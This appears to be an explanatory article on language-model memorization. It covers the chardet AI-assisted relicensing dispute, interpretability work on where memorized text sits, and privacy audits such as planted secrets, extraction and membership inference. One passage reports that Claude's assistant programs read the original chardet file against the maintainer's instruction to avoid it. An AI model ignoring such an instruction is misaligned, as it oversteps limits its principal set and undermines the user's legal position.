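chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a file uses, meaning how its bytes stand for letters. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's code in 2006. Its licence, the LGPL, is a *copyleft* licence, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012 and wanted a more permissive licence, partly so that Python's standard library could include it. He rewrote it in five days with Anthropic's Claude, and chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the release of the new version,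 7.0.0, to March 2, under the permissive MIT licence.

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence and called the change "an explicit violation of the LGPL" (quoted by robin_reala in *Original chardet author disputes maintainers' relicensing claim as LGPL violation*). According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), he also argued that Blanchard's "ample exposure" to the old code ruled out any clean-room defence.

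In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard replied with logs of the work and results from several similarity tools, including JPlag and Copydetect, which uses the same fingerprinting method as MOSS.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0, an ordinary update | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, with the old detection code kept | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% |
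| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, the rewrite | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% |

The middle row shows that the average score can be low even when one version derives from another. Blanchard accepts that version 6.0.0 derives from 5.2.0, but its average JPlag score is only 3.30% because he had added a lot of other code. JPlag's average divides the matches by the combined size of both versions, while its maximum divides them by the size of the smaller one. The maximum of 1.30% is therefore the informative figure for the rewrite. It comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens, and Blanchard prints all three. One pairs a list of language codes with some unrelated settings, and the other two are routine code for loading libraries and reading a command's options.

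This is good evidence that the rewrite contains no substantial identical or renamed code. Blanchard also reports that Git, which records changes to the project, attributes no line of version 7.0.0 to Pilgrim. That adds little, since the result would be the same if someone had reworded every line. Git attributes all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, although Claude generated the code.

None of these tools measures design, so Blanchard applies the test from *Altai*. The old library runs dozens of detectors in parallel, and each keeps its own running score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages in order, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the possibilities. To show that the remaining similarities are ordinary, he points to detectors that other programmers wrote for Firefox, Google and IBM. They all rule out encodings that the bytes make impossible, then rank the rest by statistics.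 This comparison filters out ordinary similarities in the same way as giving one task to several programmers, though IBM's detector is not fully independent because it drew on the Mozilla research behind chardet.

One overlap that Copydetect found is a table that pairs related encodings, such as "ascii" with "Windows-1252". Blanchard says anyone could arrive at these pairs from the Unicode specification. But his log shows that Claude's assistant programs read the old file `universaldetector.py` in full, against his general instruction to avoid the old code, and extracted a table of encoding names from it. The new table probably came from that file. Like the constants in *Gates Rubber*, it is evidence of copying even if copyright does not protect it. The log also shows that the main detection code was already finished by then, and that Blanchard had written most of the file himself.

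Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. As far as Fontana knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material that survived in the new version. Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with an even more permissive one, 0BSD, which chardet's changelog now lists for 7.0.0. Blanchard says that no court has yet ruled on a rewrite made with AI. On the published evidence, his copyright case looks stronger than Pilgrim's, but the evidence does not show that the rewrite was independent.

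### A clean room with a trained model

In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes the new code without ever reading the original (*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, 2026). Altai's rewrite of OSCAR came close to this, so any feature it still shared with ADAPTER probably came from the task or the specification.

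That explanation is weaker when the model trained on the original, because any shared feature might also have come from its memory. Claude had evidently learned a lot about chardet. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old library without looking anything up, it explained the tables that the detectors use and how they work together. But it got the hierarchy of detectors wrong, left several out, and invented names for states that have only numbers in the code. Claude seems to have memorized the design without reliably memorizing the wording, although it might have learned some of this from articles about chardet. Asking it about comparable libraries released after its training would show how much it could guess.

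*Altai* does not require a clean room. The court compared the finished programs after filtering, so a rewrite that shares no protected material with the original would pass however its author worked. Contamination matters when the rewrite does share protected material. A company with a genuine clean room could then argue that its programmers arrived at the same design independently, which would be much harder to prove for a company whose model had trained on the original. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that copyright can protect parts of a program's interface, which a clean room for source code does not address.

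These questions now affect much larger programs. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses ArtCraft, a set of free programs that the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly built with Claude Opus 5.5 to replace seven Adobe applications. The project describes them as clean-room rewrites, but Guadamuz notes that nobody outside it yet knows how much of the code Claude wrote. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers, has moved to a copyleft licence after finding what it regards as AI-assisted "license laundering".

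Low similarity scores cannot settle whether such a rewrite was independent, because a model can use a memorized design without repeating the code. *Launder-Bench* (2026) gives the same caution about its own detectors. It collects rewrites made by coding agents and records which program each one came from, so researchers can measure how often a detector misses a known copy. They cannot measure this by calibrating a test only on unseen programs.

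A more direct test would apply counterfactual memorization to design. One version of a model would be trained with the original program, and another without it or any close relative. Each would write the program many times from the same specification, and the evaluator would compare how closely their designs resembled the original's. Removing every relative from the training data would be very difficult for a library as old and widely copied as chardet, but for a program published last month, an existing model can serve as the version that never saw it.

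## Looking inside the model for memorized and general computation

Evaluators often cannot tell from outputs alone whether a model recalled an answer or computed it, so researchers have also looked for differences inside the model. If recall and computation used different parts of the model, an evaluator could tell them apart by monitoring those parts, and a developer might be able to switch off recall alone. So far, researchers can suppress recitation while leaving many other abilities intact, but doing so also impairs arithmetic. They also disagree about where in the model memorized text is stored.

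### The parts of a model and how to test them

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of *layers*. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer adjusts and passes to the next. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. A *feedforward block*, which contains many units called *neurons*, then processes each token separately. Pythia 12B, one of a family of models with public training data, has 36 layers with 40 heads in each.

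To find the parts behind a memorized text, such as Jones's sentence about the crow, researchers usually take four steps:

1. Collect texts that the model can recite and comparable texts that it cannot.
2. Rank the model's parts by their effect on the recitation. A *gradient* measures how much a tiny change in a weight or activation would change the probability of the memorized words. *Patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another, for example from a run on Jones's opening into a run on a different fable. *Ablation* disables a part, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average value.
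3. Disable or alter the highest-ranked parts and see whether the model still recites the text.
4. Check what else changed, including other memorized texts, predictions of ordinary text, and abilities such as logic.

Each step can mislead. If most of the memorized texts are code and the non-memorized texts are prose, the ranking will find parts that handle code. A successful ablation shows that recitation depends on a part, but not that the part holds the text. Removing a part that the model needs to read its prompt would also stop recitation. A successful ablation also doesn't show that the search found every relevant part, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out.

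*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a stronger test, which tries to restore a small transformer's memory of sequences it has forgotten. The researchers train a model on one set of sequences, then on a second set until it forgets the first. They then combine the feedforward blocks from before the second round of training with the attention heads from after it. If the feedforward blocks stored the first set, this hybrid should be able to recall it.

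### Guessing the rest of a text and recalling it

Early studies linked memorization to different layers. In 2024 Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues found that memorized paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers, nearest the input, and identified one attention head in those layers that was strongly associated with memorization. The same year, Huang, Yang and Potts concluded that a memorized paragraph is not stored in any single place. In their account, the lower layers use certain trigger phrases in the prompt to encode a few influential tokens of the continuation, and the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of language. In 2025 Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced recitation by disabling attention in the highest layers, and the model otherwise performed about as well as before.

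*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) suggests that these studies tested different mixtures of text. Some passages that a model completes exactly are easy to predict from the prompt, such as a list of drawing commands numbered Y2, Y3, Y4 and so on. Others are not, such as a news article about a Germanwings pilot that appears 783 times in Pythia's training data. Dentan and colleagues say the model *guesses* the drawing commands and *recalls* the article.

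Researchers collected 64-token passages that Pythia models could complete exactly when given the first half. They counted a passage as guessed if it followed a repeating or counting pattern, or if its two halves shared much of their wording. They then trained small image-recognition networks on maps of which tokens the attention heads linked. These networks could tell guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages apart, with an F1 score of at least 89.0% for every category (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). Networks trained on the four categories from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* did much worse, with a lowest score of 64.7%. Four categories are harder to tell apart than three, but after adjusting for chance, the lowest scores are still about 84% for the three categories and 53% for the four.

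Guessed passages stood out most in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of Pythia 12B, where attention heads linked tokens to similar ones in the first half of the passage. Recalled passages stood out in the last few layers, where heads linked each token to the few just before it. This could explain the earlier disagreement, because Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr's dataset were code, which is full of repetition.

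The distinction between guessing and recall is useful, but Dentan and colleagues define guessing to cover only passages that repeat themselves or follow a template. Their method would count a common proverb as recalled, even though it is also easy to predict. Comparison with unseen texts would be a better test. Attention heads link repeated tokens, so it is unsurprising that attention maps show repetition. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they did not disable any layers.

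More recent results suggest that code is not the whole explanation. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) excluded code and self-repeating passages and still traced memorization mainly to the lower layers of Pythia models, especially the feedforward blocks. They measured how training on a passage changes the weights, whereas Dentan and colleagues measured attention while the model reads the passage. Perhaps the lower layers hold most of the information and the upper layers turn it into exact words, but neither study tested this.

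Eichin and colleagues also set the weights they had identified to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing no more than 0.02% of the weights stopped the model from reciting nearly all of the 64 test passages and had little effect on its predictions for 64 control passages. In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation. A head that every recitation depends on seems more likely to help the model process its prompt than to store all the memorized texts. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) likewise reports that removing redundant attention heads from Pythia models and GPT-2-XL suppresses recitation.

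When Eichin and colleagues tested passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, the model unexpectedly failed to reproduce between 10% and 20% of them exactly. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

### Removing what few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted the components of a model's weights by how widely the training data uses them, then removed the least widely used. They did not search for the parts behind particular texts.

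The method relies on *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 texts. A direction that all of them depend on might have a curvature of 1 for each text, so the average is also 1. A direction that only one memorized text depends on might have a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. Directions used for memorization therefore have high curvature for a single text but very low average curvature across the whole collection.

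Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so they estimated it separately for each weight matrix W. The estimate uses two smaller matrices, A for the activations that enter W and G for the gradients that come back to it. If vᵢ and uⱼ are eigenvectors of A and G, with eigenvalues μᵢ and λⱼ, then

W = Σ cⱼᵢ uⱼvᵢᵀ, where cⱼᵢ = uⱼᵀWvᵢ,

and each component uⱼvᵢᵀ has an estimated curvature of λⱼμᵢ. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In OLMo 2 7B, they did this to two matrices in the feedforward block of each of layers 23 to 25.

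They compared this edit with two others. *BalancedSubnet* learns which weights to disable from examples of memorized and ordinary text. *Singular value truncation* is a standard compression technique that does not use curvature. The table also shows *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit to OLMo 2 7B | Training passages still recited | Historical quotations still recited | Perplexity |
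|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like its examples but left most of the quotations memorized. The curvature edit needed examples of memorized text only to choose which layers to edit. But singular value truncation did about as well, so these figures are weak evidence that curvature itself matters. In the 1B version of OLMo 2, however, the curvature edit did better on the quotations, leaving 27.7% of them memorized, compared with 39.6% for truncation.

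The effects on other abilities are more informative:

| Task | Share of original performance kept after the curvature edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy hardly fell on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. In mathematics, the edit mostly damaged arithmetic. On a problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

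Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized components even when the model has not memorized the answer. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, low curvature means that few tasks use a component, not that it holds memorized text. An evaluator who saw the model using low-curvature components could not conclude that it was recalling an answer.

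An experiment with an image classifier, trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images, gives clearer results. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of the mislabeled images and the correct label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the correct label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in the earlier experiments with modular addition, memorized answers had been overriding a rule the model had learned.

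Curvature is less useful for judging individual items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how the loss of image generators curves as the input image changes. This curvature could show that a model had begun to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image it had trained on.

### Fewer exact copies, more similar ones

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model writes, a technique called *steering*. They wanted to intervene only at tokens where memory matters. For each token, they calculated

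ω = log p(token, model under test) − log p(token, reference model),

where the reference model has had less exposure to the text. In their example, the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is", so ω is near zero there, but only the model that trained on the sentence expects those digits. This resembles counterfactual memorization, applied to single tokens.

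The reference model needs different training data from the model under test. In a small test, reference models that had not been trained on the texts separated memorized sequences from others perfectly, scoring 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. When the reference was a copy of the model under test with random noise added, the score was 0.58.

From the tokens with high ω, they calculated one direction for detecting similar activations and another for making the memorized tokens less likely. As the model generates text, the system applies the second direction only when the activations strongly match the first. The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B. An output counts as similar if its embedding is close to the original's but its wording differs.

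| Steering strength | Exact copies | Similar but not exact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.307 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.356 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.299 | 0.440 |
| 30 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

Weak steering cut exact copying by more than half, but similar outputs became more common. A developer who measured only exact copies would overstate the benefit, as they would with the output filters that left plots intact.

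This does not show that the model stores wording and meaning separately. An output that differs from the original by one token counts as similar, so part of the increase may be near-exact copying rather than paraphrase. Zhang, Shang and Li also did not report how often outputs for unseen passages would count as similar. The total of exact and similar outputs fell at every steering strength, so similar outputs replaced only a small part of the lost exact copies. Strong steering reduced both.

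Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the main test on Pythia-2.8B, recitation fell from 52.9% to 6.9%, but perplexity rose from 21.8 to 28.3. The memorized text remains in the weights, so anyone who has them can turn the steering off.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a model that together perform one function. Showing that paraphrase and rule use have separate circuits would require one intervention that stops a model from retelling Jones's fable in any words but leaves it able to calculate the water level in a jar, and another that does the opposite. None of these studies attempts this. The curvature edit comes closest, since it suppresses recitation and spares logic, but it damages arithmetic, which also follows rules. Zhang, Shang and Li say their method does not establish that memorized and general computation are separate. Evaluators therefore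 cannot yet use a circuit to decide whether a paraphrase came from a particular text.

### Whether the methods agree

In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia tested whether localization methods find the neurons that store memorized information. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes their two benchmarks. In one, the researchers know where the memorized information is and check whether a method finds it. In the other, they remove the neurons that a method selects and see what the model forgets. Methods adapted from *pruning*, which shrinks a network by removing parts it doesn't need, looked promising. But removing the selected neurons often damaged the model's memory of other texts too.

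Later comparisons show how much the choice of method matters. Zhang, Shang and Li applied several existing methods to two Pythia models:

| Method | Passages still recited, Pythia-2.8B | Passages still recited, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| Hard Concrete | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Slimming | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| Subnet | 8.0% | 85.0% |
| BalancedSubnet | 5.9% | 86.7% |

Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed most recitation from the smaller Pythia model and almost none from the larger. Zhang, Shang and Li were testing these methods as baselines for their own, and other settings might have worked better. BalancedSubnet did well in Merullo and colleagues' test on OLMo 2 7B, which is about the size of the larger Pythia model. Even so, an evaluator cannot rely on a method whose results vary this much to find where a model stores a memorized text.

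Two studies report close agreement, but neither looked for memorized passages. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three ways of ablating neurons gave the same pattern for broad skills in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that two ways of scoring an intervention selected the same heads and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for one task. Each study varied only one step of a single procedure, and agreement is easier to get that way than between separate procedures.

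Memorized content may not have a fixed location. *Finding DoRI* (2025) searched for different inputs that make an image generator produce the same memorized image, and found that they caused very different activations. It concludes that memorized images only appear to be located in particular layers. If language models behave similarly, disabling the parts that one prompt uses to produce a memorized text might not stop other prompts from producing it. Researchers should therefore test an ablation with prompts that they did not use to choose which parts to disable.

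### Whether models learn classes before words

Researchers also disagree about whether models learn general patterns first or build them up from memorized examples. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied this using 450 versions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, saved during its training. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" often come before a recipient ("to the family"), while "go" and "walk" come before a place ("to the airport"). For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the word after "to the" in real sentences. They then measured how far apart these averages were for each pair of verbs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

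Differences between these two classes emerged 50 training steps before differences between verbs within a class. For two other classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both kinds of difference emerged at the same time. In a simple model that only counted the words that occur with each verb, differences between individual verbs emerged first. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 is biased towards learning abstractions first.

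Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that learners with no abstractions can produce the same order. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb has 50 preferred next words, some common to all the verbs, some common to its class, and the rest mostly its own. The learner keeps a separate record for each verb, so nothing it learns about "give" affects "sell". After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a next word as

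(count of that word + k) / (n + 1,000k).

A larger k makes the learner more cautious. After seeing a word once, the learner gives that word a probability of about 50% if k is 0.001, but 0.2% if k is 1. The table shows which differences appeared first. In the remaining runs, at least one of the differences never appeared.

| k | Between classes first | Between verbs first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
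| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% |

A second simulated learner moves smoothly from equal probabilities to each verb's true probabilities, without random variation. It also learns each verb entirely separately, yet class differences appeared first in 85% of its runs.

The order is misleading because the two criteria are not equally strict. The class criterion requires only that distances between classes are consistently larger than distances within them, however small both are. The verb criterion requires the average distance within a class to exceed 0.01. A learner with distances of about 0.003 between classes and 0.002 within them meets the class criterion but fails the verb criterion, although verbs in the same class already differ. A cautious learner's distances stay small for a long time, so it tends to meet the class criterion first.

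This objection to using the order of learning as evidence of abstraction is convincing, but as Houghton and Kapatsinski say, it does not show that GPT-2 is a pure memorizer. They also doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a neural network, since part of what distinguishes "give" from "go" is what "give" shares with "sell".

A better test uses cases that separate records cannot cover. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on artificial languages. In one language, a word from group N always follows a word from group M, and a word from group Q always follows one from group P. The models soon gave nearly all the probability after an M word to N words, even in test sentences with new pairs. But separate records would be enough to produce this result, because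 each M word had appeared with about 40 of the 50 N words in training.

Their test with artificial words is stronger evidence. They gave the models lists of numbers that lay between the average M word and the average P word and matched no word in the vocabulary. Within a few hundred training steps, the models predicted N words near the M end and Q words near the P end. A model that had only stored each word separately would have nothing stored for these artificial words. After much longer training, the largest model lost this ability but still predicted the right group fairly well after real words.

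For a second language, Wang and colleagues calculated how many bits a model could save by knowing only the grammar. Each sequence has six words from a vocabulary of 60, so guessing uniformly takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. The grammar allows two million sequences, and picking out one of them takes 20.93 bits. The grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits, and any further saving must come from memory of particular sequences. Early on, the savings on training sequences and unseen sequences rose together towards this limit. Later, the larger models exceeded it on training sequences and got worse on unseen ones. So these small models generalized before they memorized, but they went over a small dataset many times, whereas large language models see most of their training text only a few times.

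In Pythia-1B, memorization and general learning overlapped during training. Eichin and colleagues found that within the first 1% of training, passages the model would end up memorizing had become easier for it to predict than control passages. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would memorize. Its score on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time.

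They also studied why some passages need many repetitions before the model memorizes them. For passages that appear more than five times in the training data, training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned, and repetition restored it. The rarer passages that the model memorized lay in directions that training on other text hardly affected. These findings come from only 32 passages in each group. They also rely on estimated training updates, because the Pythia developers did not save everything needed to reconstruct the real ones.

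At step 10,000, a simple classifier predicted with 90.6% accuracy which of the 128 passages the model would end up memorizing. A developer could use such a classifier to find passages at risk of being memorized before training ends. However, half of the passages in this test were memorized. Memorized passages are much rarer in ordinary training data, so most of the passages the classifier flagged there would probably be false alarms.

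## Applying the results to privacy

A copyright filter discards the facts that a privacy test has to find. An invented line from a clinic's files might read, "Nora Veldt, 52, of 14 Quay Street, has had epilepsy since May and can no longer drive." Her name, age, address and illness are all facts. Without them, only a few ordinary words remain, so a model that reproduced the whole line would copy almost nothing that copyright protects.

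| Level | Output | Does it harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The line as it stands in the file | Yes |
| Near-exact wording | "Nora Veldt, aged 52, of 14 Quay St, has had epilepsy since May and can't drive any more." | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Seizures forced Ms Veldt of Quay Street to give up her car." | Yes |
| Fact alone | "Yes", in answer to "Does Nora Veldt have epilepsy?" | Yes, if the answer depends on her record |
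| Structure, with her details | "A woman of 52 in Quay Street stopped driving after seizures began in May." | Yes, if only one person fits |
| Structure, with invented details | "Omar Finch, 37, of 2 Mill Road, has had asthma since June and can no longer run." | No |
| Idea or rule | "People with epilepsy often have to stop driving." | No |

Revealing private information about a person harms her however the model words it, as long as the output still identifies her. The harm can also occur before the model outputs anything about her. If everyone in the training data attended an epilepsy clinic, anyone who works out that her record was in the data learns her diagnosis.

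A privacy test still needs a filter, but this one removes what anyone could infer about Nora without her record. If 1% of people her age have epilepsy, a model that estimates her chance at 1% reveals nothing about her in particular. A model that estimates 90% probably learned from her file or another document about her.

A developer can audit a model for such leaks in four steps:

1. Before training, plant invented secrets in the data. Afterwards, measure how well the model has memorized them.
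2. Prompt the finished model for details of real people in the data.
3. Ask about the same people in new words, and check what a user could infer from the answers.
4. Test whether an outsider could tell that a particular record was in the data.

### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, with rank 1 for the most probable, and defined

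exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank).

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂ 10⁹ − log₂ 1, or about 30, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it would have been about 20. A number that the model never saw is equally likely to take any rank, so its exposure has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 10. Exposure is therefore a calibrated p-value on a logarithmic scale (p = 2^−exposure), with the unused numbers as controls. These controls are unusually good because the researchers chose the planted number at random from the same list.

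Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. They inserted random phrases into the training data between one and 10,000 times and trained on about a billion sequences. The rarest phrases showed no sign of memorization, and even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10. This means the phrase ranked in the top thousandth of the candidates, not that it was 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative, as the paper describes it, because exposure measures rank rather than probability. If the phrase had three free words from a vocabulary of 20,000, about 8 billion phrases would still rank higher.

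Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes that ranking can detect a slight rise in a secret's probability even if the model never outputs the secret, but that the scores depend on the set of candidates. A four-digit PIN can never score above 13.3, even if the model outputs it on request, whereas a nine-digit number can score 20 with nearly 1,000 other candidates ranked above it. An auditor should therefore report the size of the candidate set with every score.

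Planted secrets can also be the wrong kind of text for an audit. Some organizations train a model on real records and release only *synthetic text* that the model generates. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that such text can leak significant information about the records. Highly improbable secrets are the easiest to detect in a model, but they left less trace in the synthetic text than more natural ones did. An auditor who planted only random strings might therefore approve synthetic text that exposes ordinary records.

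How often a secret occurs also matters, and near copies count as occurrences. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 invented sequences of 100 tokens into public-domain books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. They then tested how well the model's probabilities separated these sequences from 100 similar ones they had left out. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen left-out one, so guessing would give 0.5.

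| What the training data contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |

Many developers delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, partly to reduce memorization. In this experiment, four evenly spaced changes to a copy were enough to avoid deletion. Shilov and colleagues also found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in The Pile, a public training collection, had a near copy differing by at most four tokens. Deleting exact repeats would therefore do little to protect someone whose address appears in ten slightly different form letters. But the altered copies still share most of their wording, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts repeated in quite different sentences. The reworded biographies in *Hubble* test that more directly.

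### Extraction, rewording and inference

To test for extraction, an auditor gives the model what an attacker might already know, such as Nora's name and street, and asks for the rest. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence containing a US social security number in the training data, and their small model completed the number from its first two to four digits. Nobody could guess the other digits, but a model could guess details such as nationality, so for those the auditor also needs to test comparable people who do not appear in the training data. A failed extraction is again only weak evidence that the model has not memorized the information.

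The auditor should then ask the questions again in different words and accept answers in any wording. A filter against exact copying gives only "a false sense of privacy", as Ippolito and colleagues put it.

Some leaks involve no memorized sentence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn a total of €480,000. The sixth must therefore earn €70,000, although neither document gives that figure. A model trained on both documents could let a user work out this salary, and a search for copied text would not detect the leak.

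Counting every correct inference as a leak is the opposite mistake, because a correct inference about someone can come from other people's data. In another of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new customer. The prediction is about the customer but reveals nothing from the customer's own record, because the old data didn't include it.

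### Membership inference

A *membership inference attack* tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a collection of web text. To attack a model, they compared its predictions on each record with those of 128 reference models, some trained with the record and some without it, and checked which group the model resembled.

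When each model saw a typical amount of text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and the largest model was among the least vulnerable. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights. Repetition makes records easier to detect, but in normal training the attack was not much better than guessing.

Average results can understate the risk to the most exposed people, so Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data of the 140-million-weight model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, whereas guessing would have found about 500 because half of all the candidates were training records. In practice, training records may be a much smaller share of the candidates. If the share had been 1%, only 2.4% of the records flagged by the same attack would have been training records.

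None of the 713 was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so an auditor who tested only extraction would have missed all of them. This result comes from one small model that saw its data once, and the two tests might agree more for records that recur often.

Membership inference also has limits. Predictions for many individual records changed with the order of the training data. An outsider usually cannot train 128 versions of a commercial model, and attacks that need less computation often do barely better than guessing. Several studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for such attacks, but the texts the model had not seen were newer than its training data, so the attacks may only have detected the difference in dates. An attack on one document can also miss personal details that the model learned from a different document.

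### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount. *Differential privacy* instead sets an upper limit on what one record can reveal. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

Suppose ε is 0.7, so that e^ε is about 2, and δ is small enough to ignore. Let S be the set of all models that would reveal Nora's epilepsy to a particular questioner. If training without her record produces such a model 1% of the time, training with it can do so at most about 2% of the time. S can include models that reveal it by paraphrase, by a one-word answer or through clues, so the guarantee covers every level of generality at once, whatever prompts the questioner uses.

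Developers usually do this by changing each training step. The program calculates separately how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. No single record can then move the weights far, and the noise hides much of the effect it still has.

The guarantee weakens when a fact appears in several records. If ten records mention Nora's epilepsy, the factor of 2 applies ten times and becomes about 1,000. Since 1,000 times 1% is more than 100%, the guarantee no longer limits the probability. A diagnosis in one file therefore gets much better protection than a phone number on hundreds of web pages. A developer could treat everything about one person as a single record, but would first have to find it all. A large ε also weakens the guarantee. At ε = 10, even a single record could raise the probability 22,000-fold.

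In the 2018 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, only differential privacy eliminated the memorization of planted secrets, and it made the models somewhat less accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a much larger Google model, with 1 billion weights, that was trained with differential privacy from the start on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. The paper warns that applying the method only during fine-tuning may create a false sense of security, because the original training data stays unprotected. It also says that models trained with differential privacy still perform less well than ordinary ones.

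*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured part of the difference with FactScore, the percentage of an output's factual statements that a reference source supports.

| Test set | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Pretraining | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

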